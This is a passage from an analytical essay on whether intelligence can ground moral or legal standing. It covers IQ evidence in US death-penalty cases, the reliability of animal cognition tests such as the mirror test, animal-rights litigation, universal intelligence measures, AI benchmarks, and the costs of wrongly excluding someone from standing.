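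Justice Sonia Sotomayor defended the dismissal in an opinion published with the U.S. Supreme Court's order. She pointed out that even Alabama did not claim that one method was correct. None of the three experts at Smith's hearing, including Alabama's own, had calculated a composite, a mean or a median. Each had formed a clinical judgement from all the scores and other evidence. She knew of no state legislature or appeals court that required judges to combine scores by a formula, and thought the Court should not be the first to do so.

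Sotomayor also argued that the trial judge had followed the advice of psychologists' professional associations, which warn against relying on test scores alone, especially near the cut-off, and recommend looking closely at what a person does from day to day. On this view, an IQ score is evidence about intellectual functioning rather than a definition of it.

Justice Samuel Alito replied for the dissenters that courts need workable rules. In his opinion, also published with the U.S. Supreme Court's order, he recommended using a composite score where the necessary statistics are available and the median score where they are not. He would also let an expert assess where the scores cluster. If any of these methods put a prisoner's IQ above 70, a court could reject the claim without considering adaptive functioning. Otherwise, he warned, a man's life would depend on which expert the judge found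 more believable. Both lower courts had admitted that the outcome of Smith's case depended largely on this.

Alito is right that the lowest score should not decide a case. He imagines a pupil who takes an IQ test every year for twelve years and scores between 90 and 100 ten times, in the 80s once and 71 once. A court that looked only at the margin of error around the 71 would have to let the pupil's claim proceed, although his IQ is plainly not 70. But the appeals court had already told the Supreme Court that it did not use such a rule.

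A formula would leave judges with more discretion than Alito suggests. He would let a court reject a claim based on a composite score only if the score's range stayed above 70. If each of Smith's tests has an SEM of 3, his composite has an SEM of about 1.4 or 1.5. If the tests correlate at 0.9, the 95 per cent range is 70.8 to 76.3, and the court can reject his claim. If they correlate at 0.8, the range is 69.4 to 75.2, and the court has to consider his adaptive functioning. Experts who disagreed about Smith could disagree about the correlation instead. As Sotomayor noted, Alito's third method is itself an expert's judgement. A state could still make its decisions more consistent by choosing a method and a confidence level before anyone knew which prisoners they would help.

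In a part of his opinion that only Justice Clarence Thomas joined, Alito argued that a person's higher scores are probably the more accurate ones. Anxiety, illness, lack of sleep and lack of effort all lower scores, he wrote, while nothing makes a test overestimate intelligence. The first claim is plausible, but lucky guesses, practice and outdated norms can all raise a score. Dale Watson, a psychologist whose work both justices cite, calls it a false belief that people can never score above their true IQ. Alito's argument is also hard to reconcile with his next one, which assumes that a person's scores form a bell curve around his true IQ, because scores distributed that way are too high as often as they are too low.

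Sotomayor cited a claim in the other direction, from the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities. It told the Court that when all a person's scores are far below 100, his true score is probably lower still, because of regression to the mean. The association has the name wrong. Regression to the mean brings the best estimate of a true score closer to 100. If the average of Smith's five tests has a reliability of 0.978, which follows from a correlation of 0.9, the estimate is:

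100 + 0.978 × (74.6 − 100) = 75.2

The association's claim does fit a composite. The 75.2 is the average Smith could expect if he took many more tests, while the 73.5 shows how unusual his results are compared with other people's averages over five tests. Both are above 70, but a prisoner with slightly lower scores could have one figure above 70 and the other below, so a law with a cut-off of 70 needs to specify which it means.

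Smith's lawyers had found 43 cases since 2014 in which courts evaluated several scores, and another 13 that may have involved them. Sotomayor used the 43 cases to argue that there was no urgent need for guidance, and Alito used all 56 to argue that there was.

### Thomas's case against the exemption

Thomas wrote separately that the Court should overrule *Atkins*. He argued that the Eighth Amendment originally banned certain cruel methods of punishment, and that a murderer's IQ has nothing to do with the method of execution. English common law protected people it called "idiots", but only those so disabled that they could not tell good from evil. The Supreme Court once estimated that such people had IQs of about 25. Thomas observed that Smith's IQ is about triple that, but IQs cannot be compared as ratios.

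Thomas also thinks the exemption degrades people with a mild intellectual disability, because it groups them with infants and animals, who cannot know better. This would be a strong objection if the Court had ruled that such people are not responsible for what they do, but *Atkins* allows states to convict them and imprison them for life. Courts treat teenagers similarly. Since 2005 no state has been able to execute someone for a crime committed before the age of 18, and few people think this puts 17-year-olds on a level with animals.

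### Busby, Saldaño and Fuston

Edward Busby was due to be executed in Texas a week before the Court dismissed Smith's case. He had scored 77, 81, 79, 74 and 81 on IQ tests, and had asked the courts to lower the scores because the tests' norms were out of date. A psychologist hired by the defence concluded that he had an intellectual disability, and the state's expert said she could not dispute it. Prosecutors proposed a life sentence. But the state judge refused to adjust the scores and found the evidence about Busby's daily life too weak, as a dissenting judge recounts in the Fifth Circuit's *Busby v. Guerrero* (2026). The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, postponed the execution, and one of its judges said he wanted to wait for the ruling on Smith. On 14 May the Supreme Court lifted the postponement, and Texas executed Busby the same day. Jackson (2026), in *Guerrero v. Busby*, had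 objected that Texas was now insisting on an execution it had once tried to abandon.

Victor Saldaño scored lower, with 73 on a test given by the defense and 74 on one given by the state. All three experts, including the prosecution's, concluded that he had an intellectual disability. Evidence about his life supported their conclusion. As a child he repeated sixth grade and had trouble washing, feeding and dressing himself. Cars hit him twice because he could not follow his family's explanations of how to avoid them.

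Saldaño had not raised his intellectual disability claim in earlier appeals, so Texas law required him to present strong evidence to get a hearing. The state's highest criminal court decided in one paragraph that he had not, although prosecutors supported his request. The Supreme Court declined to review the case on 22 June 2026. In her dissent in *Saldaño v. Texas*, Sotomayor (2026) wrote that Texas might now execute him without any court having decided whether he is intellectually disabled. Other Texas prisoners have done better. *SCOTUS denies intellectual disability claim for Texas death row inmate* (Runnels, 2026) reports that 20 men with such claims have left the state's death row since 2017.

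Under Oklahoma law, a defendant who has ever scored 76 or above on a proper individual IQ test cannot be considered intellectually disabled, whatever his other scores. A jury sentenced Ronnie Fuston to death for shooting a man in his home. He had scored 59, 69, 75 and 81, and the trial court refused to hold a hearing on whether he was intellectually disabled because of the 81. On 21 August 2026 a federal appeals court let that decision stand, by two votes to one on this point. Tymkovich (2026), in *Fuston v. Quick*, explained for the majority that the Supreme Court had never clearly established that a prisoner with such mixed scores must get a hearing.

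Federal courts can overturn a state court's decision in these cases only if it was contrary to clearly established Supreme Court law or applied that law unreasonably. The majority cited the dismissal of Smith's case as a sign that the law was still unsettled, but said it might have ruled differently if it had been free to decide the question itself. Judge Allison Eid disagreed, in an opinion reproduced in LAW.co's *Fuston v. Quick* (2026). She accepted that courts do not know how to weigh several scores, but thought this was a reason to hold a hearing. Fuston was twelve when he scored 81, and he later suffered a head injury while boxing in high school, so the high score may have been accurate at the time but wrong a few years later.

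Oklahoma's rule also penalises people for taking more tests, because later scores cannot undo a single score of 76 or above. Suppose a man has a true score of 70 and takes four tests. With an SEM of 3, he has about a 9 per cent chance of scoring 76 or above at least once. With an SEM of 4.5, which better fits the retest results for people with low IQs, his chance is about 32 per cent.

The methods that Alito recommends would lead to different conclusions about Fuston. His mean is 71 and his median is 72, but his composite is 69.8 if the tests correlate at 0.9 and 68.5 if they correlate at 0.8. None of these figures is very trustworthy, because random error cannot easily explain the 22-point gap between his highest and lowest scores. Before combining the scores, a court would need to find out at a hearing whether his abilities had changed or one of the tests had gone wrong.

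The outcomes of these cases do not follow the scores. Fuston had the lowest average of the four men and got no hearing, while Smith, who never scored below 72, will not be executed. Smith won largely because a judge heard the experts and believed his side, and the higher courts did not overturn that finding. Higher courts also left the opposite finding in place in Busby's case.

### Whether adaptive functioning is easier to measure

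If IQ scores are too uncertain to settle a close case, a court might look to adaptive functioning for a clearer answer. Psychologists measure it with standard scales. They ask someone who knows the person well, in an interview or a questionnaire, about everyday tasks such as handling money, keeping appointments and getting along with others. The answers produce a score on the same kind of scale as an IQ.

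Ratings of adaptive functioning depend heavily on who gives them. A mother and a teacher may rate the same child differently because they see him in different places and expect different things of him. The problem is worse in death-penalty cases, where witnesses may have to remember how a man behaved 30 years earlier, and his relatives know that their answers could save him. His present behaviour is a poor guide, since prison staff decide when he eats, sleeps and washes. IQ tests avoid most of these difficulties because an examiner watches the person solve the problems. Adaptive functioning is therefore probably measured less reliably than IQ in capital cases.

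Smith's hearing shows that such evidence may settle little. Witnesses described his trouble with shopping, bank accounts and living independently, and his school had placed him in a category for children with an intellectual disability. But he read at an eleventh-grade level on one test, and even his own expert admitted that this result did not fit the diagnosis. A judge has to weigh a result like that against the evidence of disability, and there is no agreed scale for doing so.

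Adaptive functioning is valuable evidence because it is different from IQ, but for the same reason it cannot do much to correct an IQ score. Sansone and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.48 between the two. Suppose the same correlation holds in the general population, and two men each score 74 on an IQ test with an SEM of 3. If one has an adaptive score of 100 and the other has 60, the best estimates of their true IQs differ by only about one point. With an SEM of 4.5, the difference is about two points.

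Alito therefore has a good argument against using Smith's trouble with groceries to conclude that his IQ was really 70 or below. But his argument matters only if the first part of the legal test is about IQ. If it is about intellectual functioning more broadly, being unable to plan a week's shopping is direct evidence of a deficit, and may reveal a problem that IQ-test puzzles miss. Alabama's definition mentions both intellectual functioning and an IQ of 70, so each side can find support in it.

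Alito also complained that details such as whether a man cooked his own food have little to do with how much he is to blame for a murder. This is true, but an IQ score has the same weakness. The Court exempted people with an intellectual disability because many struggle to control impulses and foresee consequences. Neither an IQ test nor a questionnaire about housework measures those abilities directly.

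Requiring both a low IQ and poor adaptive functioning makes mistaken exemptions from the death penalty less likely, but wrongful executions more likely. If courts correctly recognise each condition in 90 per cent of the prisoners who have both, and their mistakes about the two are unrelated, they will recognise both in only 81 per cent. The other 19 per cent will be wrongly denied the exemption.

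## Comparing intelligence across species and machines

Courts in death-penalty cases compare a prisoner with other people, but human test norms can't be used to score a crow or a chimpanzee. Psychologists could test a few hundred chimpanzees and set their average at 100. A chimpanzee who scored 120 would then be clever for a chimpanzee, but nobody would know whether she was cleverer than a crow who scored 90 among crows. To rank the two together, researchers would need a test that measures the same ability in the same way in both species. This property, called measurement invariance, is already hard to achieve among children who speak different languages.

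Animals also differ in their senses, bodies and interests. Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart (2020), in *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, explain that a comparison is fair only if every animal can perceive and handle the test materials and wants to take part. Most male marmosets, for example, are red-green colour-blind and most females are not, so a puzzle with red and green cups could make the females look cleverer. Small changes in a task can also affect the results. Baboons and macaques judged quantities better when experimenters showed them inedible tokens instead of food. Researchers regularly check whether human tests measure what they should, but Schubiger and colleagues found that they have rarely checked animal tests.

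In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 two-year-old children. The chimpanzees did as well as the children on tasks about space, quantity and cause, while the children did better than both ape species on social tasks. But the experimenters were human, so only the apes had to understand a member of another species.

*Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that researchers later adapted these tasks for eight hand-raised ravens, which performed about as well as adult great apes. The ravens reached this level at about four months old, but no raven age clearly corresponds to age two in children.

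### The mirror test

The best-known animal test is supposed to detect self-awareness, which Fletcher, Warren and Tooley all connected with being a person. An experimenter puts a coloured mark on a part of the animal's body that it can see only in a mirror. The animal passes if it touches the mark only when it has a mirror. The American psychologist Gordon Gallup reported in 1970 that chimpanzees could pass. According to *If a fish can pass the mark test*, about 65 per cent of human infants pass by 18 months, and some people never do.

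Researchers have also reported that elephants, dolphins and magpies pass the mirror test, but Gallup and James Anderson argued in 2020 that the evidence was conclusive only for chimpanzees and, to some degree, orangutans. The magpie result depends on stickers, which a bird may be able to feel. *Mirror-Mark Tests Performed on Jackdaws Reveal Potential Methodological Problems* (Soler, Pérez-Contreras and Peralta-Sánchez, 2014) describes a repeat of the experiment with a related species. The jackdaws removed the stickers about as often without a mirror as with one.

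Failures are just as hard to interpret. Gorillas failed the mirror test in many studies, but Koko, who was raised by humans, passed. One explanation is that gorillas normally avoid looking each other in the face, and so avoid looking closely at their reflections. *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates* (Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary, 2025) adds that only 30 to 40 per cent of individuals pass even among great apes, elephants and magpies. If each animal has a 35 per cent chance of passing, all the animals will fail in about one in twenty studies of seven animals, and in more than one in four studies of three.

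Kohda's team also found that the colour of the mark can determine the result. They tested the cleaner wrasse, a small fish that eats parasites off other fish. When the mark was brown, like a parasite, 37 of 38 fish swam to the mirror and then scraped their throats. When it was blue or green, none of ten fish did. A researcher who used only blue marks would have concluded that cleaner wrasse cannot recognise themselves.

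Critics reply that an animal might pass by noticing that the reflection moves when it does, without having any idea of itself. The team therefore showed the fish still photographs. Fish that had already used a mirror attacked photographs of strangers but not of themselves. They also scraped their throats after seeing a brown mark on a photograph of themselves, but not after seeing one on a photograph of a stranger. Kohda and his co-authors conclude that the fish have a mental image of their faces. This is good evidence that they recognise themselves, although it comes mainly from the group that first made the claim.

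Even so, recognising one's own face falls well short of Tooley's requirement, the concept of a self that continues through time. Kohda and colleagues warn against inferring from a pass on the mirror test that an animal can think about its past or future. If a law gave a right to life to every individual that passed the test, it would protect a cleaner wrasse that passed with a brown mark but leave out about a third of 18-month-old children. It would also exclude dogs, which pay little attention to mirrors but pass what may be an equivalent test with odours.

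### Whether an animal gets the same result twice

A test that ranks individual animals should put them in much the same order when they repeat it. Cauchoix, Chow and colleagues (2018), in *The repeatability of cognitive performance*, combined 44 studies of 25 species, from snails to humans. They calculated repeatability, which resembles the reliability of a human test:

repeatability = variation between individuals ÷ (variation between individuals + variation within individuals)

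Average repeatability in animals ranged from 0.15 to 0.28, depending on whether the animals repeated the same task or did different tasks meant to measure the same ability, and on how the researchers adjusted for practice, age and sex. If scores follow a bell curve, a repeatability of 0.28 means that 41 out of 100 random pairs of animals would swap rank on a second test. At 0.15, about 45 would, compared with 50 by chance. On a scale like IQ, a repeatability of 0.28 gives a standard error of measurement of nearly 13 points, compared with 3 to 5 for a full human test.

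This comparison is somewhat unfair to the animals, because an IQ test combines a dozen or so tasks. If researchers could average twelve equally good tasks that all measured one ability, a repeatability of 0.28 would rise to:

12 × 0.28 ÷ (1 + 11 × 0.28) = 0.82

Animals learn from repeated testing, lose interest or get tired, and researchers don't know whether the tasks measure a single ability. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* describes a study of 200 pheasant chicks in which the birds showed no consistent differences in problem solving across three foraging tasks. Motivation may have affected their performance more than ability did.

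Great apes give steadier results. In *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities* (2023), Bohn, Eckert and colleagues tested 43 apes at Leipzig Zoo every two weeks for a year and a half. In one task, food was hidden in one of two cups, and the ape had to infer where it was from the rattle when an experimenter shook that cup. In another, the experimenter shook the empty cup, and the ape had to infer from the silence that the food was in the other. The apes also chose between five pieces of food and seven, followed a person's gaze, and could wait 20 seconds for a larger reward.

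On four of the five tasks, scores from half a session had a reliability of about 0.75, which implies about 0.86 for a full session. More than three-quarters of the reliable differences between apes lasted from one session to the next, so few of them came from an ape having a good or bad day. On the fifth task, a choice between five and seven pieces, the reliability for half a session was only about 0.5, although the apes as a group chose the larger amount more often than chance at every stage. This task therefore gave good evidence that apes can compare quantities, but it was a poor way to tell which ape was best at it.

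Bohn and colleagues declined to rank the species. They had 24 chimpanzees but only eight bonobos, six gorillas and five orangutans, so one unusual animal could change a species' average. The two chimpanzee groups differed from each other, which suggests that upbringing or daily life mattered as well as species. The study was still large for the field, where the median sample is seven.

### A general factor in animals

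Tasks given to animals could support a single score if animals that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, as people do. In *The evolution of general intelligence*, Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) distinguish two versions of this pattern. They use g for a general factor that varies among individuals of one species, and G for one that varies among species, with some species doing better than others across many tasks.

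The evidence for g is best in mice, where one factor usually accounts for 30 to 40 per cent of the variation. Mice with high g scores also do better on separate tests of attention and reasoning. Results for chimpanzees are mixed. William Hopkins and colleagues found a general factor among 99 chimpanzees, and results were stable when they retested 86 of them two years later. Herrmann's team had used most of the same tasks with 106 chimpanzees and found no general factor. But they found none among the children either, so the tasks may have been poorly suited to detecting one.

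To test for G, one team compared 62 primate species using published reports of tool use, social learning, deception and similar behaviour. A single factor accounted for 65 per cent of the variation. Another team combined experiments on 24 kinds of primate and found that great apes did best overall. However, two studies that directly compared individuals from several species found no general factor.

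A factor that accounts for 36 per cent of the variation is also less impressive than it sounds. Many of these studies used a method called principal component analysis. If every pair of tasks has the same correlation, r, and there are k tasks, the first component accounts for:

share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k

In a principal component analysis of five uncorrelated tasks, the first component explains 20 per cent of the variance. If every pair of tasks has a correlation of 0.2, that share rises to 36 per cent. *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (2020) warns that researchers who misuse such methods can find spurious results. In *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution* (2017), Shuker, Barrett and colleagues replied to Burkart's team that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction, so finding it in animals reveals little about how their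 minds work or evolved.

Even strong evidence for g in every species would not put them on one scale, because a factor calculated from mice only compares mice with other mice. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* makes the same point about more modern statistical methods. They estimate ability relative to the population tested, so results from two populations are not properly comparable, even on the same test. The species-level factor G does compare species, but it gives each species an average. A rule about the standing of individuals based on G would have to assume that every gorilla has a typical gorilla's abilities.

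### Brain size and neuron counts

A brain measurement would avoid the problems of motivation and eyesight. Absolute brain size puts elephants and many whales above humans, so in 1973 the American psychologist Harry Jerison proposed comparing an animal's brain with the size expected for its body. For mammals, with both masses in grams, his encephalisation quotient is:

quotient = brain mass ÷ (0.12 × body mass^(2/3))

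By this formula, a dog that doubled its weight through overeating would lose 37 per cent of its quotient without becoming any less able. Capuchin monkeys have a higher quotient than gorillas, although great apes did better in the comparison of 24 kinds of primate. The same researchers found that absolute brain size predicted primates' results better than the quotient did.

Counting neurons does not clearly rank species by intelligence. In 2014 Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues estimated that an African elephant has 257 billion neurons, about three times as many as a human. But nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. In the cerebral cortex, humans have about 16 billion neurons and elephants about 6 billion. By one estimate, though, the long-finned pilot whale has about twice as many neurons in its cortex as a human. Birds have no neocortex,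 the layered tissue that makes up most of a mammal's cortex, so researchers who include them must first decide which part of a bird's brain to count.

Scientists choose between brain measures partly by checking which best predicts behaviour. Because a brain measure's credibility depends on behavioural tests, it cannot settle a dispute about which of those tests are fair.

### Steven Wise's scale

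Steven Wise, an American lawyer who founded the Nonhuman Rights Project, used numbers to argue for legal rights in his book *Drawing the Line* (2002). He based these rights on "practical autonomy". Wise explained in *A law for the jungle* (2002) that a being has practical autonomy if she can want things, can act intentionally to get them and has some sense that her life is her own, even if she cannot reason like an adult human.

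Wise borrowed his scale from the zoologist Donald Griffin. Cupp (2007) describes the method in *A Dubious Grail*. Scientists cannot yet know how much an animal feels, wants or understands about itself, so Griffin used a value between 0 and 1 for the probability that it has such abilities. To choose each value, Wise read studies of the species, visited researchers and animals, and considered whether the animals could recognise themselves in mirrors, use symbols, communicate and solve complex problems.

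| Category | Value | Wise's examples | Legal rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Close to 1 | Great apes, bottlenose dolphins | Yes |
| 2 | Above 0.5 | African elephant, grey parrot (0.78), dog (0.68), honeybee (0.59) | Only near the top |
| 3 | Exactly 0.5 | Probably most species, about which too little is known | Undecided |
| 4 | Below 0.5 | None named | No |

An animal above 0.9 would have rights to bodily liberty and bodily integrity, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Don't slander your parrot*. People could not confine it in a laboratory or experiment on it. Wise thought judges should also protect some animals below 0.9 as a precaution. He named grey parrots and African elephants but not dogs, so in practice his lower cutoff was between 0.68 and 0.78.

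The newspaper's reviewer questioned the precision of Wise's scores, asking why a honeybee should get 0.59 and not 0.58 or 0.6. Cupp adds that Wise called consciousness the "bedrock" of his theory while admitting that scientists and philosophers could not agree on what it is. Wise also relied heavily on a few famous animals, such as Koko the gorilla and Alex the parrot, and the dog he assessed was his own. No second assessor scored the same evidence independently, so nobody knows whether another careful reader would have given the parrot 0.78 or 0.6.

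The values are also easy to misread. On Griffin's scale, a value of 0.59 means that a bee is slightly more likely than not to have the relevant abilities. The reviewer instead took the values as amounts of autonomy, with 1 equal to a human. Because the values are probabilities, a new study can change them even though the animal's abilities stay the same. Cleaner wrasse, for example, would probably have belonged in category 3 or 4 before anyone tested them with brown marks.

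If the values are probabilities, Wise's main cut-off is surprisingly strict. A judge who wanted to do the least expected harm would grant rights whenever

p × harm of wrongly refusing > (1 − p) × harm of wrongly granting

where p is the probability that the animal is autonomous. A cut-off of 0.9 makes sense only if wrongly granting rights is nine times as bad as wrongly refusing them. Even a cut-off of 0.75 implies that it is three times as bad. Wise, who called it a grave wrong to violate an autonomous being's body, can hardly have believed that. He was looking for a rule that judges might accept, and he wrote that if he could choose freely, he might make the capacity to suffer enough.

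Wise also made an argument from equality that needed no scale. A baby born without most of its brain cannot feel or think but has a legal right to bodily integrity. If the law protects the baby, he argued, it is hard to justify refusing the same protection to an animal with far greater abilities. In a 2017 article, Cupp worried that such comparisons might lead society to see personhood as a matter of individual ability, and that people with severe cognitive impairments could then gradually lose protection.

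### Elephants and chimpanzees in court

The Nonhuman Rights Project has asked American courts to free chimpanzees and elephants through habeas corpus, a procedure for challenging unlawful imprisonment. Scientists testify for it about the animals' abilities. According to Famous Trials' *The Case AGAINST Recognizing Animals as "Persons" for Legal Purposes*, the group argues that autonomy is sufficient for a right to liberty, but not necessary. Under that argument, a baby can keep her rights without passing any test.

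A New York appeals court rejected this argument in 2014 in a case about a chimpanzee named Tommy. The judges held that legal rights come with duties, which chimpanzees cannot bear. Babies cannot bear duties either, but the judges answered that human beings collectively can. The court therefore applied a standard of mental ability to a whole species rather than to individuals.

The project's best-known client was Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo. In a study published in 2006, researchers gave the mirror test to three elephants there, and Happy was the only one who repeatedly touched the mark on her head. In 2022 New York's highest court ruled against her, five to two. The majority accepted that elephants are intelligent and deserve compassion, but held that habeas corpus protects the liberty of human beings. It also feared that a ruling for Happy would cast doubt on keeping pets and farm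 animals. The two dissenting judges thought the evidence of her abilities mattered, and that a court should have considered whether her confinement was unjust.

In January 2025, the Colorado Supreme Court ruled unanimously against five elephants at a zoo in Colorado Springs. Colorado law allows a "person" to seek habeas corpus, and the judges held that an elephant is not a person, however sophisticated its mind might be. The elephants' abilities therefore had no bearing on the result, whereas in New York an elephant's abilities had at least divided the judges. The Michigan Court of Appeals also rejected a petition for seven chimpanzees in October 2025.

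A more accurate intelligence test would not have helped the elephants in either state, because neither majority doubted the scientists' evidence. Courts elsewhere have ruled for animals without measuring their intelligence. In 2016 an Argentine judge ordered a zoo to send a chimpanzee named Cecilia to a sanctuary. In 2022 Ecuador's Constitutional Court held that wild animals have rights because they are part of nature, which has rights under the country's constitution, so the court's reasoning does not depend on how intelligent an animal is.

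### A universal measure of intelligence

A test for every species would ideally work for machines too. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a definition that mentions no particular body, sense or kind of question. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment could be a maze, a game of chess or anything else that responds to the agent's actions and gives it rewards. The agent's score is:

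intelligence = the sum, over all environments, of 2^(−K) × V

V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it. Simpler environments count more, because each extra bit halves an environment's weight. An environment with a 3-bit program, for example, has a weight of 2^(−3), or one-eighth.

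Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because there are infinitely many environments and no general method can find the shortest program for each one. To confirm that a program is the shortest, someone would have to know what every shorter program does. Some of those run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can always identify which ones do. Researchers can only approximate the score by sampling environments and using a measure of complexity that is easier to compute.

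The score also depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer on which the programs run, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. Suppose the only environments are a maze and a game of chess. One agent is perfect at the maze and useless at chess, and a second is the reverse. If the maze takes a 3-bit program and chess takes a 10-bit one, the first agent scores 0.125 and the second about 0.001. On a machine where chess takes 3 bits and the maze takes 10, their scores are reversed.

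Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that for any agent a computer can run, some reference machine gives it nearly the highest possible score. The definition leaves the choice of machine open, though people may find some machines more natural than others. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although nearly all environments are more complex than that. An official who used the measure to decide standing would have to choose a machine, and that choice could determine which agent scored highest.

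### Giving tests to AI systems

People compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and sometimes using human IQ tests. A language model that answers as many IQ questions correctly as a person at the 98th percentile may get a reported IQ of 130. But IQ norms describe people, and the model's training data may have included similar or identical questions, so memorisation could account for the score.

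Researchers have recently examined whether such scores measure the same ability in a machine as in a person. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) applies a strict standard from psychology, under which a test is valid only if the system has the attribute being tested and differences in that attribute cause differences in the score. High reliability cannot establish either condition. A language model might agree every time that it worries about the future, but that would not show that it feels anxiety.

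*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of many such studies, concludes that the same test does not measure the same underlying property in people and in language models. Much of its evidence comes from personality questionnaires, but it also covers reasoning. In one study, leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3, matched human accuracy on reasoning puzzles but often relied on shortcut rules the puzzle makers had not intended. Newer models may do this less, but their accuracy alone would not show whether they do. Researchers have to examine how a model reached its answers, or change the puzzles so that the shortcuts stop working.

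Benchmarks built for machines avoid human norms but still need checking. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) stresses that checking is especially important for abstract abilities such as reasoning, because researchers disagree about whether good results are signs of intelligence. One check, set out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), is whether tests of mathematical reasoning correlate more strongly with one another than with tests of other abilities. If they do, they probably have something in common. But larger models tend to score higher on most benchmarks, so a general factor among models may partly reflect their size and need not be the ability that g summarises in people.

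Most current writers on the moral status of AI do not use intelligence as the criterion. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that an AI system might matter morally because it is conscious, or because it is an agent with goals and plans of its own. Agency overlaps with intelligence because planning requires some intelligence, but a system could solve hard problems on request without having goals of its own. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness may depend on being alive, in which case a machine could become far more intelligent than any human without being conscious.

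Long, Sebo and colleagues recommend examining how a system works inside as well as what it does. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch explains why a language model's behaviour is poor evidence of feeling. When a crab guards a wound, biologists can treat this as a sign of pain because it did not learn the behaviour from descriptions of people in pain. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing about feelings, so it can produce convincing descriptions of pain whether or not it feels any.

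## Whether unreliable measurement defeats a hierarchy of standing

The errors in measuring intelligence give opponents of an intelligence-based rule an argument that does not depend on any particular theory of moral status:

1. Anyone who bases standing on intelligence has to judge individuals.
2. Wrongly denying a being standing is a grave wrong.
3. The available measures put some of those near any line on the wrong side of it, and they do not place different groups or species on one scale.
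4. Nobody should settle so grave a matter with a measure that makes such mistakes when a safer rule is available.
5. Therefore, nobody should use intelligence to assign standing.

Evidence from IQ tests and animal experiments supports the third premise well. The fourth premise is the easiest to dispute, because it depends on how often mistakes happen, how bad they are and what the alternatives are.

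Even if every premise is true, the conclusion is only about what people should do. It does not follow that everyone who counts morally counts equally. A man can be guilty of a murder that no court could ever prove, and one being might have a higher status than another although nobody could find out which. Arneson (1999), in *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, makes a similar point about Kant, who sometimes seems to infer that people have equal worth from the fact that nobody can know anyone's real motives. Arneson replies that the main issue is whether people are equal in status, not whether it is reasonable to act as if they were. (Kagan's practical realism narrows this gap, because it fits moral rules to what people can know.)

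Arneson also sketches a careful version of the argument from unreliability. People should get equal consideration unless there is a good reason to treat them differently. A difference in rational autonomy, the ability to govern one's life by reasons, might in principle be such a reason. But rational autonomy has many dimensions, so someone who does well on one may do badly on another, and a single performance may be misleading. The people who judge it are also prone to prejudice. Arneson thinks these points apply especially strongly to governments.

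He doubts that they fully explain why people believe in equality. He says that many people are undoubtedly more intelligent than he is, but he would still insist that his right to live as he chooses counts for as much as anyone else's.

### The cost of wrongly excluding someone

An official who wants to do the least expected harm can weigh the two possible mistakes against each other, as in the calculation for Wise's animal scale. If wrongly excluding a man is 99 times as bad as wrongly including him, she should exclude him only if she is more than 99 per cent confident that he is below the line.

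On a bell curve, 99 per cent confidence requires a score 2.33 standard errors of measurement (SEMs) below the line. If the line is 40, the man would have to score about 33 or less with an SEM of 3 points, and about 21 or less with an SEM of 8. An SEM of 8 is plausible for very low scores. If Whitaker's two ranges for the adult Wechsler test are 95 per cent intervals, they imply SEMs of very roughly 7 and 12.

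| How bad wrongful exclusion is, compared with wrongful inclusion | Confidence needed | Highest score for exclusion (SEM 3) | Highest score for exclusion (SEM 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% | 40 | 40 |
| 9 times as bad | 90% | 36 | 30 |
| 99 times as bad | 99% | 33 | 21 |
| 999 times as bad | 99.9% | 31 | 15 |

These figures favour the rule because they ignore regression to the mean. If the official adjusts for it using the general population's average, the highest score that would exclude the man in the 99 per cent row falls from 33 to about 30 with an SEM of 3. With an SEM of 8 it falls from 21 to about −6, so no possible score would be low enough. This adjustment is probably too large, since very low scores are more common than a bell curve implies. Even without it, many tests could not produce any of the scores below 40 in the table, because their minimum is about 40.

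The official has to choose the ratio of harms herself, because no test can supply it. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as harmful as a wrongful acquittal, a court should be about 91 per cent confident of guilt before it convicts. Someone who loses standing loses more than most convicted prisoners do, so a higher ratio seems right for denying standing. But wrongly granting standing can also do harm. If a government stopped all medical research on a species that did not in fact have standing, people might die for lack of treatments.

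The calculation also assumes that intelligence is the right criterion. Suppose the official is 95 per cent sure that it is, and thinks the man counts morally if it isn't. Even if a perfect test put him far below the line, she would be only 95 per cent confident that excluding him was right. To reach 99 per cent, she would have to be at least that sure of a disputed moral theory. Some philosophers reject this reasoning because they doubt that moral uncertainty works like uncertainty about a test score. For those who accept it, doubt about the criterion is a reason not to exclude anyone, however accurate the test.

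### Clear cases and wide margins

The argument from unreliable measurement has limited force because most cases are nowhere near the line. If the standard error of measurement is 3, an adult who scores 100 is 20 standard errors above a line at 40, and nobody needs a test to know that a permanently comatose patient cannot reason. Arneson observes that American law gives people with severe intellectual disabilities or dementia the full protection of equality, although there is very little doubt that their abilities are reduced. If unreliable tests were the only reason to protect people, those with the most obvious disabilities would be the first to lose protection.

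But being far from the cutoff protects a person only against small errors. Leilani Muir's two scores were 25 points apart, and a test session that goes wrong may reveal nothing about a person's ability. A graded criterion has no single cutoff, so nobody can be a safe distance from it.

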